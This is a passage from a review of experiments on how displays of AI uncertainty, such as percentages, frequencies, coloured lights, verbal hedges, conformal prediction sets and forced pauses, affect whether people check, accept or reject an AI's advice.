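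Pharmacists looked at the filled bottle for a median of 0.80 seconds when they worked alone, 0.80 with the ticks and crosses, and 0.92 with the histogram added. They spent a median of 0.27 seconds on the histogram, so reading it doesn't account for the extra time on the pills. Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram confused pharmacists or made them second-guess the AI, so they went back to check the pills.

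But the order in which pharmacists looked at things doesn't fit this explanation very well. If the histogram usually prompted them to recheck the pills, we would expect more of them to look at the filled bottle last. With the histogram, they looked at the bottle last in 24% of cases and at the histogram last in 51%. With only the ticks and crosses, they looked at the bottle last in 48% of cases. Many may instead have inspected the pills first and then used the histogram to confirm a decision.

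*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (2025), by Lester, Rowell and colleagues, reports that the pharmacists who saw the histogram decided faster than those who saw only the ticks and crosses. They took 5.4 seconds instead of 6.3 when the AI rightly rejected a bottle, and 7.6 instead of 9.3 when it wrongly rejected one. The shorter times could mean that the histogram made people think less, although the eye-tracking could be read as showing the opposite. The groups had only 15 people each, and those with the histogram were on average seven years younger, which could explain some of the difference in speed.

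The histogram did not clearly improve decisions either. The researchers describe it as a safeguard against bad advice, because pharmacists who had it caught 83.3% of the misfilled bottles the AI approved, compared with 76.7% for those without it. But each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so the difference is 25 versus 23 correct decisions out of 30. Pharmacists with the histogram also rejected about 6% of the bottles the AI rightly approved, compared with about 1% without it. Overall, they were right 93.1% of the time with the histogram and 94.2% without it.

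Total task time can overstate how long people spend on a diagnosis, because some of it goes to the software's controls. In another eye-tracking study, *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems* (2024), experts read dental X-rays with and without an AI. With the AI, they looked at the controls for 5.5 seconds instead of 2.3. Their time on the X-ray rose from 49 to 54 seconds, but this could have been chance.

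Researchers also use eye movements and pupil size to estimate mental effort. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) describes the usual interpretations: larger pupils indicate more effort, longer fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) indicate difficulty there, and more jumps between spots indicate searching or rereading. These measures could catch effort that people don't report in questionnaires. However, the effort can also come from struggling to understand a chart, and pupils also respond to screen brightness.

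Few experiments combine such measures with an AI uncertainty display, and pupil or brain recordings are especially hard to find. Lester and colleagues had no pupil data. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), researchers recorded brain activity and pupil size while people used a music recommender. Both measures were related to the recommender's accuracy, but the study doesn't show how people react to a displayed probability. In *Eye-tracking as a lens into meta-reasoning*, 54 students wore eye-tracking glasses while solving geometry problems, and the best model for predicting their confidence included eye-tracking measures. Eye movements may therefore reflect how sure people feel as well as how hard they are thinking.

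### How demanding people find the work

An easier way to measure effort is to ask people how hard they worked. After each set of ten images, Rezaeian and colleagues asked the clinicians two questions from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. Neither adding probabilities nor using more detailed displays significantly changed reported mental demand. Stress rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale when clinicians saw both probabilities and the tumour's location ($p = 0.015$), but not significantly when they saw the probabilities alone.

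These ratings are compatible with the longer times for low-confidence predictions. Each rating covered ten images, so it might not change if a few low-confidence predictions were very demanding and the others were easy. The clinicians also got more practice with each set, which could have made the work feel easier even as the display became more complicated.

In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) had 101 health professionals and advanced medical students make diagnoses with an AI that provided no uncertainty information, a moderate amount or a lot. Both the moderate and the large amount improved participants' cognitive load, presumably by lowering it, and the calibration of their mental models, meaning their ideas of when the AI is likely to be right. The researchers conclude that these two changes helped people accept right predictions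 and reject wrong ones, and they recommend a moderate amount of information.

They reached this conclusion with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. In its simplest form, it uses two equations:

$$M = i_1 + aX + e_1, \qquad Y = i_2 + c'X + bM + e_2$$

Here $X$ is whether a person sees uncertainty information, $M$ is their mental load and $Y$ is how appropriately they rely on the AI. The constants $i_1$ and $i_2$ are starting levels, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the variation in load and reliance that the model doesn't explain. The information's effect on reliance through load is $a \times b$, and $c'$ is the rest of its effect. In an invented example, uncertainty information lowers load by half a point ($a = -0.5$), and each extra point of load goes with a drop of 8 percentage points in appropriate reliance ($b = -8$). By lowering load,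 the information would then raise appropriate reliance by 4 percentage points.

The estimate of $b$, the link between load and reliance, is the weak point because researchers can randomize who sees uncertainty information but not who finds the work easy. Someone who knows more medicine may find the diagnoses less demanding and also be better at spotting the AI's mistakes. The analysis would then link low load to good reliance even if lowering a person's load did not improve their decisions.

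If uncertainty information did lower mental load, it is hard to argue that it works by making people think harder. People might have followed a simple rule such as "accept anything above 90%", which would reduce effort and could improve reliance if the scores were good. But the information might also have spared them from guessing how reliable the AI is, leaving more working memory for the patient's symptoms. Load ratings can't separate these explanations because they measure how much effort people felt they made, not what they were thinking about.

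### When a detailed display replaces checking

Villavicencio and colleagues recorded whether their 192 participants clicked on links or searched the web while answering eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. The AI was wrong on four of the eight. Everyone saw the same replies, but the researchers assigned 48 people at random to each of four displays:

- no uncertainty information
- a bar for the whole answer
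- a diagram that broke the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty
- red shading on individual words, darker where the AI was less certain

The researchers estimated how often each group accepted the AI's answers, how often people's final answers were right, and how sure people were of their final answers on a five-point scale.

| Uncertainty shown for | Accepted right AI answers | Accepted wrong AI answers | Confidence in own answer | Final answers right |
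|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

People who saw word-by-word shading agreed with the AI significantly more often than people without a display (73.0% vs. 67.4% of cases). But they accepted about 6 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong answers, so they were no better at telling them apart. This is consistent with the shading making people trust the AI more without making them examine its answers. Perhaps seeing a few words shaded red made the unshaded words look reliable.

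Accuracy didn't improve because the AI was right only half the time. With $A_R$ as the share of right answers that people accept and $A_W$ as the share of wrong ones, their accuracy on yes-or-no questions is

$$\frac{A_R + (1 - A_W)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{A_R - A_W}{2}.$$

Raising both shares by the same amount has no effect. Someone who copied every AI answer would have been right on 50% of questions, which is lower than any group's accuracy. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

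The step-by-step diagram led people to check less. Compared with people who had no display, they clicked on links for fewer questions (32% instead of 56%) and searched the web for fewer questions (25% instead of 34%). They also said more often that they had based their answer on the AI, but they didn't agree with it more often, and they were less sure of their own answers.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram served as a kind of "internal verification". People could look through the arguments, see which were doubtful and feel that they had checked the answer. This would also explain why they didn't finish sooner despite opening fewer sources, although they may have needed the time just to understand the diagram.

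The cost-benefit account may explain the drop in checking. In the earlier invented example, people checked an answer with a 40% chance of being wrong because they expected to gain 16 cents, more than the 5 cents needed to make checking worthwhile. If a tidy diagram convinces them that the chance is only 10%, the expected gain drops to 4 cents and they don't check.

A diagram can't replace an independent source, because the AI that wrote the arguments also supplied the uncertainty figures. It may base several arguments on a false claim, such as that freezing kills listeria, and mark them all as fairly certain. A reader could follow each step carefully, find no contradiction and accept a wrong answer.

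However, checking less may not have been entirely harmful. People who saw the diagram searched the web on 16% of questions when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong, and the second figure is about the same as the average for people without a display. They seem to have cut back mostly on checking answers that didn't need it. Even so, they didn't make more correct decisions.

It's hard to say how much of this came from the level of detail, because the displays differed in other ways too. Villavicencio and colleagues got the figures for the bar and the diagram by asking the AI how uncertain it was, then adjusted those in the diagram. They calculated the word shading from token probabilities, which can be low simply because several words would fit. The displays also looked very different, and the diagram organised the AI's reasoning as well as showing its uncertainty, so a diagram of the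 same arguments without uncertainty figures might have reduced checking just as much. The researchers argue that these differences are realistic because each level of detail needs its own method, but the comparison still can't show which difference mattered.

The findings also vary in strength. The study recorded ten measures for each question and compared three displays with no display, making 30 comparisons, of which one or two would probably be significant by chance. Three separate measures support the finding that the diagram reduced outside checking, but only one supports the finding that word shading increased agreement.

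Some participants said the uncertainty information gave them a reason to check. One who saw the bar said, "At around 50%, I had to really dig". But a display has less effect on people who would check anyway, and many people without any uncertainty information also checked the AI's answers because they already knew that chatbots make mistakes. The prominent links and search box may also have encouraged checking in every group.

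Careful checking doesn't guarantee a better answer. The researchers chose questions that are hard to answer with an ordinary web search. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right, no better than guessing. People can also open a website just to find support for what they already believe.

Logs of clicks and searches also don't record any checking that people do in their heads. Researchers could detect some of it by putting contradictions in some of the AI's replies and asking people who rejected those replies what was wrong.

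## Experiments comparing numbers, words, pictures and kinds of uncertainty

An AI system can express its uncertainty as a percentage, a count of similar cases, a coloured light, a graph or the words "I'm not sure". If people use a simple rule to act on this information, the format matters because it makes some rules easier to apply than others. For example, people can easily pick the option with the highest percentage, but they can't use coloured lights to choose between two options that are both marked yellow. Few studies comparing formats tested whether the format also affects how closely people examine the case, because most researchers recorded only whether people accepted the AI's answer.

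### Percentages and frequencies

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 lay people whether 15 photographs of skin showed cancer. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. One group saw no uncertainty information, a second saw the AI's raw confidence as a percentage, a third saw a calibrated percentage, and a fourth saw the calibrated score expressed as frequencies. Instead of "72", for example, the fourth group read that the AI would call 72 out of 100 similar images benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

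When people disagreed with the AI, only the frequency group switched to the AI's answer more often when the AI was more confident. In the other three groups, switching had no detectable relation to the AI's confidence, although two of those groups could read it as a percentage.

However, the frequencies did not protect people from bad advice. When people had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer in 57% of cases with frequencies and 44% with no uncertainty information, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI's three mistakes help to explain this. One was a cancer that it called benign with 94% raw confidence. About 43 of the 50 participants had recognised it as cancer, so this image accounted for half of the 86 cases in which people could be misled. Those participants would have given up a right answer if they followed the AI's confidence.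 The frequencies seem to have made people follow the number more closely, but there is no sign that they looked at the skin more carefully.

Cao and colleagues think frequencies are easier to understand, though people who saw them did not rate their own understanding significantly higher. The arithmetic of the display may also have contributed. The 51 is about 72% of 72, so the AI's confidence is counted twice. In the same format, a 95% prediction would give "95, of which 90" and a 60% prediction "60, of which 36". The percentage drops by 35 points between these two predictions, but the last number drops by 54, which makes the less confident prediction look much worse.

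The sentence is also odd because an AI that gives an image a 72% chance of being benign should call all 100 such images benign and be right about 72 of them. A reader who took 51 out of 100 as the AI's accuracy would think it hardly better than a coin toss. With only about a dozen people in each group, the experiment can't show whether simpler frequencies would work as well. But Zhang and colleagues found that switching followed confidence when they described confidence as a number of times out of ten.

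### The first decision limits what a display can do

In the skin experiment, people changed their first answer in only 6 of the 375 cases where the AI agreed with it. Low scores therefore almost never led people to correct a mistake they shared with the AI.

The format did affect how sure people felt about such mistakes. When the person and the AI were both wrong, the person's confidence rose by 13 points out of 100 without uncertainty information and fell by 2.5 points with frequencies. In De Neys's model, feeling less sure triggers deliberation. These people felt less sure but kept their answer, perhaps because their doubt stayed below the threshold for deliberation, or because thinking again gave them nothing better.

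People switched in 53% of the cases where they and the AI disagreed. They were less likely to switch if they had been confident, and their odds of switching (the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching) were 60% lower if their first answer was "cancer" rather than "benign". People called 59% of the images cancer at first, though only 20% were. Cao and colleagues suggest that people thought missing a cancer was worse than raising a false alarm. Someone who thinks this may keep the answer "cancer" even when they believe the AI is probably right, so their choice shows little about how they used the score.

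### Arrows, colours and traffic lights

*Trusting AI* (2025), a Concordia University study, tested pictures of uncertainty with 147 people, who chose moves in still scenes from three games. Each person saw a scene with the AI's prediction alone, chose a move, then saw the scene again with uncertainty added and chose again. In Pac-Man, thicker arrows marked the paths a ghost was more likely to take. In a football penalty, brighter green marked the better targets, and in Minesweeper, fainter squares marked less certain predictions.

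People changed their move in 56% of cases in the penalty scenes, 24% in Pac-Man and 11% in Minesweeper. These figures can't show that colour works best, because the researchers used each visual cue in only one game. A penalty taker could choose among six targets and Pac-Man among at most four directions, so differences between the games may explain much of the gap. Everyone also saw the plain version first, and no group saw it twice, so some people might have changed their move on a second look anyway. The researchers did not score the moves as good or bad. Even if the pictures caused the changes, people may have just moved away from the thickest arrow, which takes no more thought than reading the highest percentage.

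An experiment with traffic lights gives a better idea of what people do when a display offers no obvious favourite. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, had 104 people match ready-made replies to customers' emails about Wi-Fi adapters. An AI ranked eight possible replies to each email. Half the participants saw a decimal number beside each reply, and half saw a red, yellow or green light. The AI's first choice was wrong on two of the ten emails, and the right reply came second. The researchers describe two emails on which the formats had opposite effects:

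| AI's first choice | AI's second choice | People right with decimals | People right with lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, yellow | 0.24, red | 96% | 84% |
| 0.57, yellow | 0.43, yellow | 66% | 88% |

On the first email, the red light may have discouraged people from choosing the right reply. On the second, the two yellow lights made the replies look equally good. If people had guessed between them, about half would have been right. Since 88% were right, most must have used what they knew about the email and the product. The decimals gave anyone who wanted a quick answer a reason to choose the reply marked 0.57.

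So a less precise display can sometimes leave people to do more of the work themselves. But this evidence comes from a single email, and people who saw decimals did better on a third email for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. The two groups reported similar workloads, 32 out of 100 with lights and 27 with decimals, a difference that was not statistically significant. People answered that questionnaire only once, after all the emails, so it could easily have missed extra effort on one of them.

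### How a distribution becomes one number

When an AI predicts a quantity, it can show a distribution, which is a graph of the possible values and how likely each one is. A reader can study the graph's shape or take only its midpoint as the prediction.

McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, tested how the shape and spread of a distribution affect people's estimates. They asked 95 people, mostly students and researchers, to estimate the monthly rents of flats in Cambridge, Massachusetts. After a first estimate, everyone saw a model's prediction. Four of the five groups also saw a graph:

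- a narrow bell curve, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of $80
- a wide bell curve, with a standard deviation of $250
- a lopsided curve with a long tail of high rents
- a curve with two peaks

Every graph had a dotted line at the average, which the researchers labelled as the model's prediction.

The two-peaked curve is the most revealing. If it has peaks at $2,260 and $2,740, the average is $2,500, but the graph shows that a rent of $2,500 is unlikely. Someone who thinks about the graph might ask what would put this flat in the cheaper or more expensive group, such as a recent renovation, while someone who wants one number can just use the value at the dotted line.

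People who saw two peaks or a wide bell curve ended up at least as close to the average as people who saw no graph, and those who saw a narrow bell curve ended up closest. McGrath and colleagues conclude that displaying uncertainty persuades people to agree with a model, whatever the shape or spread. This is too strong, because the differences among the five groups were not quite statistically significant ($p = 0.07$). It is safer to conclude only that people showed no sign of avoiding the average when the graph made it look improbable.

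Choosing an improbable midpoint can still be sensible. McGrath and colleagues based bonuses on the average distance between a person's estimates and the true rents. If the rent is equally likely to be $2,260 or $2,740, an estimate of $2,500 is wrong by $240 either way. An estimate of $2,260 is wrong by nothing half the time and by $480 the other half, so its average error is

$$0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 480 = 240 \text{ dollars}.$$

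The midpoint is no worse than either peak under this rule, though it would be a bad choice if only near-perfect estimates earned money. A person could choose the midpoint by working this out or by looking at the dotted line, and the final estimate would be the same. The experiment also can't show whether the graphs improved people's estimates, because the researchers used the model's own predictions as the true rents to calculate the bonuses.

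### "I'm not sure, but..."

Chatbots usually express doubt in words. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways of doing this with 404 people, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. The AI got four of the eight wrong. One group saw replies without hedges. In a second group, half the replies began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...", and in a third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems...". A fourth group worked without the AI.

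The researchers chose at random which replies to hedge, so a hedge gave no clue to whether an answer was right. The AI was right half the time, as in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, so people could not have raised their accuracy just by trusting hedged answers less. To do that, they needed something else, such as a web search or their own knowledge.

| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Final answers right | Minutes per question |
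|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replies | 80.9% | 63.9% | 2.13 |
| "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.10 |
| "It's not clear, but..." | 77.6% | 67.9% | 2.03 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 1.57 |

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI significantly less often than people who saw plain replies, and were significantly more accurate. Impersonal hedges had smaller, nonsignificant effects. But the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the experiment doesn't show that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear".

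People also seemed to put in more effort when replies were hedged. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web on 34% of questions with hedged replies, compared with 23% of those with plain ones. In the impersonal group, people spent about 23 seconds longer on questions with hedged replies. One participant explained, "When the AI wasn't certain, I searched on Google."

The searches were self-reported, and the researchers' record of clicks on the AI's links showed no clear increase. The extra time may partly come from the wording. The researchers replaced the "Yes" or "No" at the start of a reply with the hedge, so people had to read further to find the AI's answer.

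People in the first-person group were right on 75.7% of questions with hedged replies and 73.6% of those with plain ones, which is not a significant difference. If each hedge had made people examine the answer it introduced, they should have done better on the hedged replies. Their accuracy on plain replies also looks higher than that of the group who saw only plain replies. Seeing some hedges may therefore have made people warier of the whole system. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system in future, which fits this explanation.

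The hedges led people to check more, but they still checked less than people without the AI. Of the people without the AI, 93% reported searching the web, compared with 19% of those who saw plain replies. On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw plain replies were right 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people without the AI.

### When hedging a right answer does harm

Hedging also has a drawback when the AI is right. In Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues' *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), 304 people rated how likely factual claims were to be true and how far they agreed with various opinions, then read an AI reply and rated them again. The AI was always right about the factual claims. The researchers wrote hedged, neutral and emphatic versions of each reply, using words such as "undoubtedly" in the emphatic ones, and varied the amount of supporting detail.

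On a 100-point scale, people moved an average of 10.6 points towards the AI's position after hedged replies, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones. They also changed sides more often after neutral replies than after hedged ones, but emphatic replies were not clearly better than hedged ones at getting people to change sides. Wu and colleagues suggest that sounding too confident makes an AI less persuasive.

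They call the neutral replies "medium confidence", but these contained no hedges, so the result isn't evidence that mild doubt works best. Xu and colleagues (2025) looked at expressed uncertainty more directly. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, people trusted the AI more, were more satisfied and performed better when it expressed uncertainty appropriately than when it sounded unsure or overconfident. People could have performed better by checking doubtful answers, or by following the AI's well-judged tone without checking anything.

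People changed sides more often when a reply contained more facts, statistics and citations. This result is just as hard to interpret, because they may have weighed the evidence or may have assumed that a reply with several sources must be reliable.

Wu and colleagues also found that some apparent rejections of the AI were misunderstandings. After each reply, they asked people which side the AI was on, and people got this wrong about 10% of the time. When people misunderstood the AI's position, they moved away from it in 75% of cases, compared with 13% when they understood it. Many of the people who misunderstood probably thought they were following the AI.

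### Does it matter where the uncertainty comes from?

Hedges can also suggest why an AI is unsure. When Kim and colleagues asked people to explain the AI's uncertainty, 21% of those who had read "I'm not sure" attributed it to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who had read the impersonal version. The second group more often attributed it to a hard question or conflicting sources. This resembles the distinction between epistemic uncertainty (from ignorance) and aleatoric uncertainty (from chance).

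Holstein and colleagues tested that distinction directly in two experiments on house prices, with 80 people in each. They called the two kinds of uncertainty "knowledge uncertainty" and "data uncertainty", taught people what the terms meant, and excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test.

In the first experiment, people estimated the price of each of 12 houses before and after seeing the AI's price range. One group learned that the uncertainty came from gaps in the AI's knowledge, and the other that it came from variation in house prices. In both groups, people gave the AI's advice less weight when the range was wider. The drop was about 50% steeper when the uncertainty came from gaps in the AI's knowledge, but this difference could have been due to chance ($p = 0.08$).

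In the second experiment, everyone saw a price range for each of 16 flats. One group also saw a label for each of the two kinds of uncertainty, rating it from "very low" to "very high". The labels made no significant difference to the average weight of advice, which was 0.45 with them and 0.48 without. People who saw the labels gave the advice less weight as either kind of uncertainty rose, with about the same effect for each kind. When both were "very high", at least half the estimates didn't move towards the AI's.

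In an analysis they had not planned as a main test, Holstein and colleagues found that people rejected highly uncertain advice more often when they saw the labels. The evidence was clear for aleatoric uncertainty and borderline for epistemic uncertainty. They suggest that the labels helped people evaluate the advice more critically, but people could also have followed the rule "ignore anything marked very high". The group without labels never saw those words, so the wording could explain the difference even if separating the two kinds of uncertainty had no effect.

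People who think about the source of uncertainty might treat the two kinds differently, because their own knowledge can make up only for epistemic uncertainty. But participants in the first experiment had little knowledge of their own to add, even if they understood the distinction. They knew only each house's number of bedrooms and bathrooms, its living space and the median income in the area. An estate agent who knew the street might have responded differently.

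### When researchers use the midpoint

Holstein and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the midpoint of the AI's range, which can make reliance look lower than it is. Suppose a person first values a house at $200,000, and then moves just far enough to enter the AI's range:

| AI's range | Midpoint | Person's new estimate | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $380,000 to $420,000 | $400,000 | $380,000 | 0.9 |
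| $300,000 to $500,000 | $400,000 | $300,000 | 0.5 |

The person accepts the AI's range in both cases, but the weight of advice is much lower for the wider range. Some of the drop that Holstein and colleagues found could come from people who followed this rule and did not trust uncertain advice any less.

A similar problem arises when a person's first estimate lies inside the AI's range. If they estimate $370,000 and the AI predicts $300,000 to $500,000, they have good reason to keep their estimate, but the formula counts this as no reliance. Wider ranges include more first estimates, so this happens more often when the AI is uncertain. Holstein and colleagues accounted for these cases in their analysis and found much lower weights of advice in them. They point out that people may feel a wide range confirms their own estimate, when it mainly shows how uncertain the prediction is.

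### Lists that should contain the right answer

An AI can show its uncertainty by giving a list of possible answers, which is longer when the uncertainty is greater, instead of one answer with a number attached. Conformal prediction is a method for building such lists so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

Suppose a program identifies objects in photographs, and we have 99 photographs with known labels that the program hasn't seen before. For each one, we calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the right label, so a high score means that the program did badly. We then sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the 90th. Suppose it is 0.85. For a new photograph $x$, the list contains every label $y$ that scores no more than this:

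$$C(x) = \{\, y : 1 - \hat{p}_y(x) \le 0.85 \,\}.$$

Here $\hat{p}_y(x)$ is the probability that the program gives label $y$, so the list includes every label with a probability of at least 15%. If the program gives "cup" 92%, the list contains only "cup". If it gives "cup" 45%, "bowl" 30%, "vase" 18% and "lamp" 7%, the list is "cup, bowl, vase".

The method works because the right label's score on a new photograph is equally likely to take any of 100 places among the 99 old scores, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th lowest of them. This holds even if the program's probabilities are badly calibrated, provided the new photographs are of the same kind as the old ones. But the 90% is an average over all photographs, so the lists could contain the right label 97% of the time for easy photographs and much less often for hard ones.

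Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested such lists on three tasks: recognising objects photographed from strange angles, naming the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. They randomly assigned people to receive no help, the program's three most likely labels, or a conformal list. They set the conformal lists to contain the right answer about as often as the lists of three did, and told people how often that was. Participants did not see the program's probabilities or label rankings.

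On all three tasks, people were significantly more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed lists of three. The lists did not always make people faster than they were without help.

This is good evidence that lists of varying length are useful, but people could have done better with them without comparing anything more carefully. The conformal lists contained between 1.7 and 2.5 labels on average, depending on the task, so many must have contained just one. Suppose 60 of 100 lists have one label and 40 have three, and every list contains the right answer. A person who picks at random from each list will get

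$$60 + \frac{40}{3} \approx 73$$

right. With 100 fixed lists of three, the same person would get about 33. Participants were surely not guessing every time, but shorter lists help even someone who is.

To test whether a longer list prompts people to compare the labels, researchers could analyze only the photographs whose conformal list has three labels. People who guess would be right about a third of the time and might answer quickly, while people who compare the labels with the picture should be right more often and take longer than they do on one-label lists. Cresswell and colleagues' main analysis used each person's overall accuracy and total time, which can't distinguish guessing from comparing.

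An unordered list at least stops people from simply taking the AI's top prediction. The two yellow lights in Markus and colleagues' experiment did the same, and most people there found the right reply for themselves. A fixed list of three also hides the top prediction, but it makes people choose even when that prediction is almost certain, whereas a conformal list makes them choose only when the prediction is uncertain.

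Cresswell and colleagues describe two earlier experiments. In 2022, Babbar and colleagues compared conformal lists with single predictions, but they hand-picked images to include cases where the single prediction was wrong, which favoured the lists. In 2023, Straitouri and Rodriguez compared people who had to choose from the list with people who could also choose something else. That freedom matters in the 10% of cases where the list omits the right answer. If the object is a jug and the list is "cup, bowl, vase", someone can carefully compare all three labels with the photograph and still be wrong, unless they also consider whether the right label is missing.

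## Experiments that make people pause or judge first

People can accept an AI's answer at once even when it comes with a percentage, a coloured light or a hedge. Cognitive forcing designs try to prevent this by hiding the answer for a while or asking people to judge for themselves first. Doctors already use similar measures, such as checklists and "time-outs" before a diagnosis, to guard against hasty first impressions. If people skim uncertainty information because nothing makes them stop, a forced pause may lead them to consider it more carefully.

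### An uncertainty message and three forced pauses

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested both approaches in one experiment with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to cut the carbohydrates without changing the flavour much. They chose an ingredient to remove and then a replacement, each from a list of about ten.

A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised in photographs of meals and suggested replacements. On a quarter of the meals, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, such as the rice on a plate of chicken and rice, and suggested replacing a different one. Anyone could find the mistake by comparing the photograph with the AI's list.

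The researchers compared six designs:

- no AI
- the AI's suggestions with an explanation, which gave the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour
- the same, plus the message "The AI is X% confident in its suggestion" whenever the AI was unsure
- suggestions that stayed hidden until the person clicked a button
- suggestions that appeared only after the person had answered, with a chance to change the answer
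- suggestions that appeared after a 30-second wait

The third design is an uncertainty display. Buçinca and colleagues classed it and the plain explanation as "simple", and compared the simple designs with the last three, which they classed as cognitive forcing.

| | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
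| Removed the ingredient the AI wrongly suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best swap, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made the best swap when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing significantly reduced overreliance on the first choice, from 64% to 48%. But people without an AI removed the right ingredient from 49% of the same meals, so forcing restored less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

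Forcing also didn't improve accuracy over all the meals. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the simple designs and 67% with the forcing designs. The 19-point gain on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong adds almost five points to overall accuracy, but the five-point loss on the rest takes away almost four.

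The uncertainty message made no significant difference to any measure compared with the explanation alone. This suggests that the information did little by itself, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect because only about 44 people used each design, and each saw three wrong suggestions with it. The researchers didn't test the message directly against a forcing design, and no design combined the two.

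It's also unclear what people did during the pause. Buçinca and colleagues hoped people would form their own answer and then test the AI's explanation against it. But someone could also spot the rice during the 30 seconds and then answer without examining the AI's suggestion.

### Does forcing mainly help people who enjoy thinking?

Need for cognition is a stable tendency to enjoy and seek out effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split the participants at the median. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of best swaps significantly in the high group, from 2% to 11%. The increase in the low group, from 3% to 6%, was not significant. The researchers concluded that forcing could widen the gap between people who like to think hard and people who don't.

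The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because a significant gain in one group and a nonsignificant gain in the other don't establish that the gains differ. On the first choice, both groups improved significantly and by similar amounts, 21 points in the high group and 17 in the low group.

Enjoying thinking did not protect people from overreliance, either. With the simple designs, the high group removed the ingredient the AI wrongly suggested 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the low group. But the low group was no better at finding the right ingredient, because it made more mistakes of its own.

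### Giving more time to doubtful predictions

These forcing designs interrupted people on every meal, regardless of the AI's confidence. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, instead used the AI's confidence to set how long people spent on each case. Uncertainty can therefore guide how people spend their time even if they never see it.

The researchers wanted to reduce anchoring, the tendency to start from a suggested answer and adjust it too little. They described it with a modified form of Bayes' rule. For someone who predicts whether a student will pass a course, and who has no prior leaning, a simplified version is

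$$\frac{P(\text{fail})}{P(\text{pass})} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{fail})}{P(D \mid \text{pass})} \times \left(\frac{P(A \mid \text{fail})}{P(A \mid \text{pass})}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $D$ is the student's record and $A$ is the AI's prediction. A person who gives the prediction its proper weight has $\beta = 1$, and an anchored person has a higher value. Suppose the record favours "fail" by 3 to 1 and the AI's prediction favours "pass" by 2 to 1. With $\beta = 1$, the odds are 3 to 2 for "fail". With $\beta = 2$, the AI's side counts as 4 to 1, and the person answers "pass". Rastogi and colleagues did not estimate $\beta$ for their participants. They measured how often people agreed with the AI.

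Their first experiment had 47 participants, who saw ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. Participants practised on 15 students with feedback and heard that the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction in view. For eight of these, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction of medium difficulty. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, in randomly ordered blocks, and could not move on early.

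People disagreed with 48% of the planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The upward trend was significant but imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per extra second. Ten seconds may be barely enough to read ten facts, so the longer limits may have helped more by giving people time to read than by encouraging them to deliberate.

For the other 28 students, people disagreed with only about 10% of the AI's predictions, whatever the time limit. The AI was wrong about seven of those students. Extra time therefore didn't make people suspicious of every prediction, but it also didn't lead them to challenge more of the AI's genuine mistakes.

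Rastogi and colleagues next worked out how to divide a limited amount of time. If the average time available per case is $\bar{t}$, the times for low-confidence and high-confidence cases, $t_L$ and $t_H$, have to satisfy

$$P(\text{low})\,t_L + P(\text{high})\,t_H = \bar{t}.$$

Their rule sets $t_H$, the time for each high-confidence case, to the minimum allowed and gives the remaining time to low-confidence cases. With equal numbers of each, an average of 17.5 seconds and a minimum of 10, each low-confidence case gets 25 seconds. The rule is optimal if extra time never lowers accuracy on low-confidence cases and never raises it on high-confidence ones, because moving time from high-confidence to low-confidence cases then can't reduce overall accuracy.

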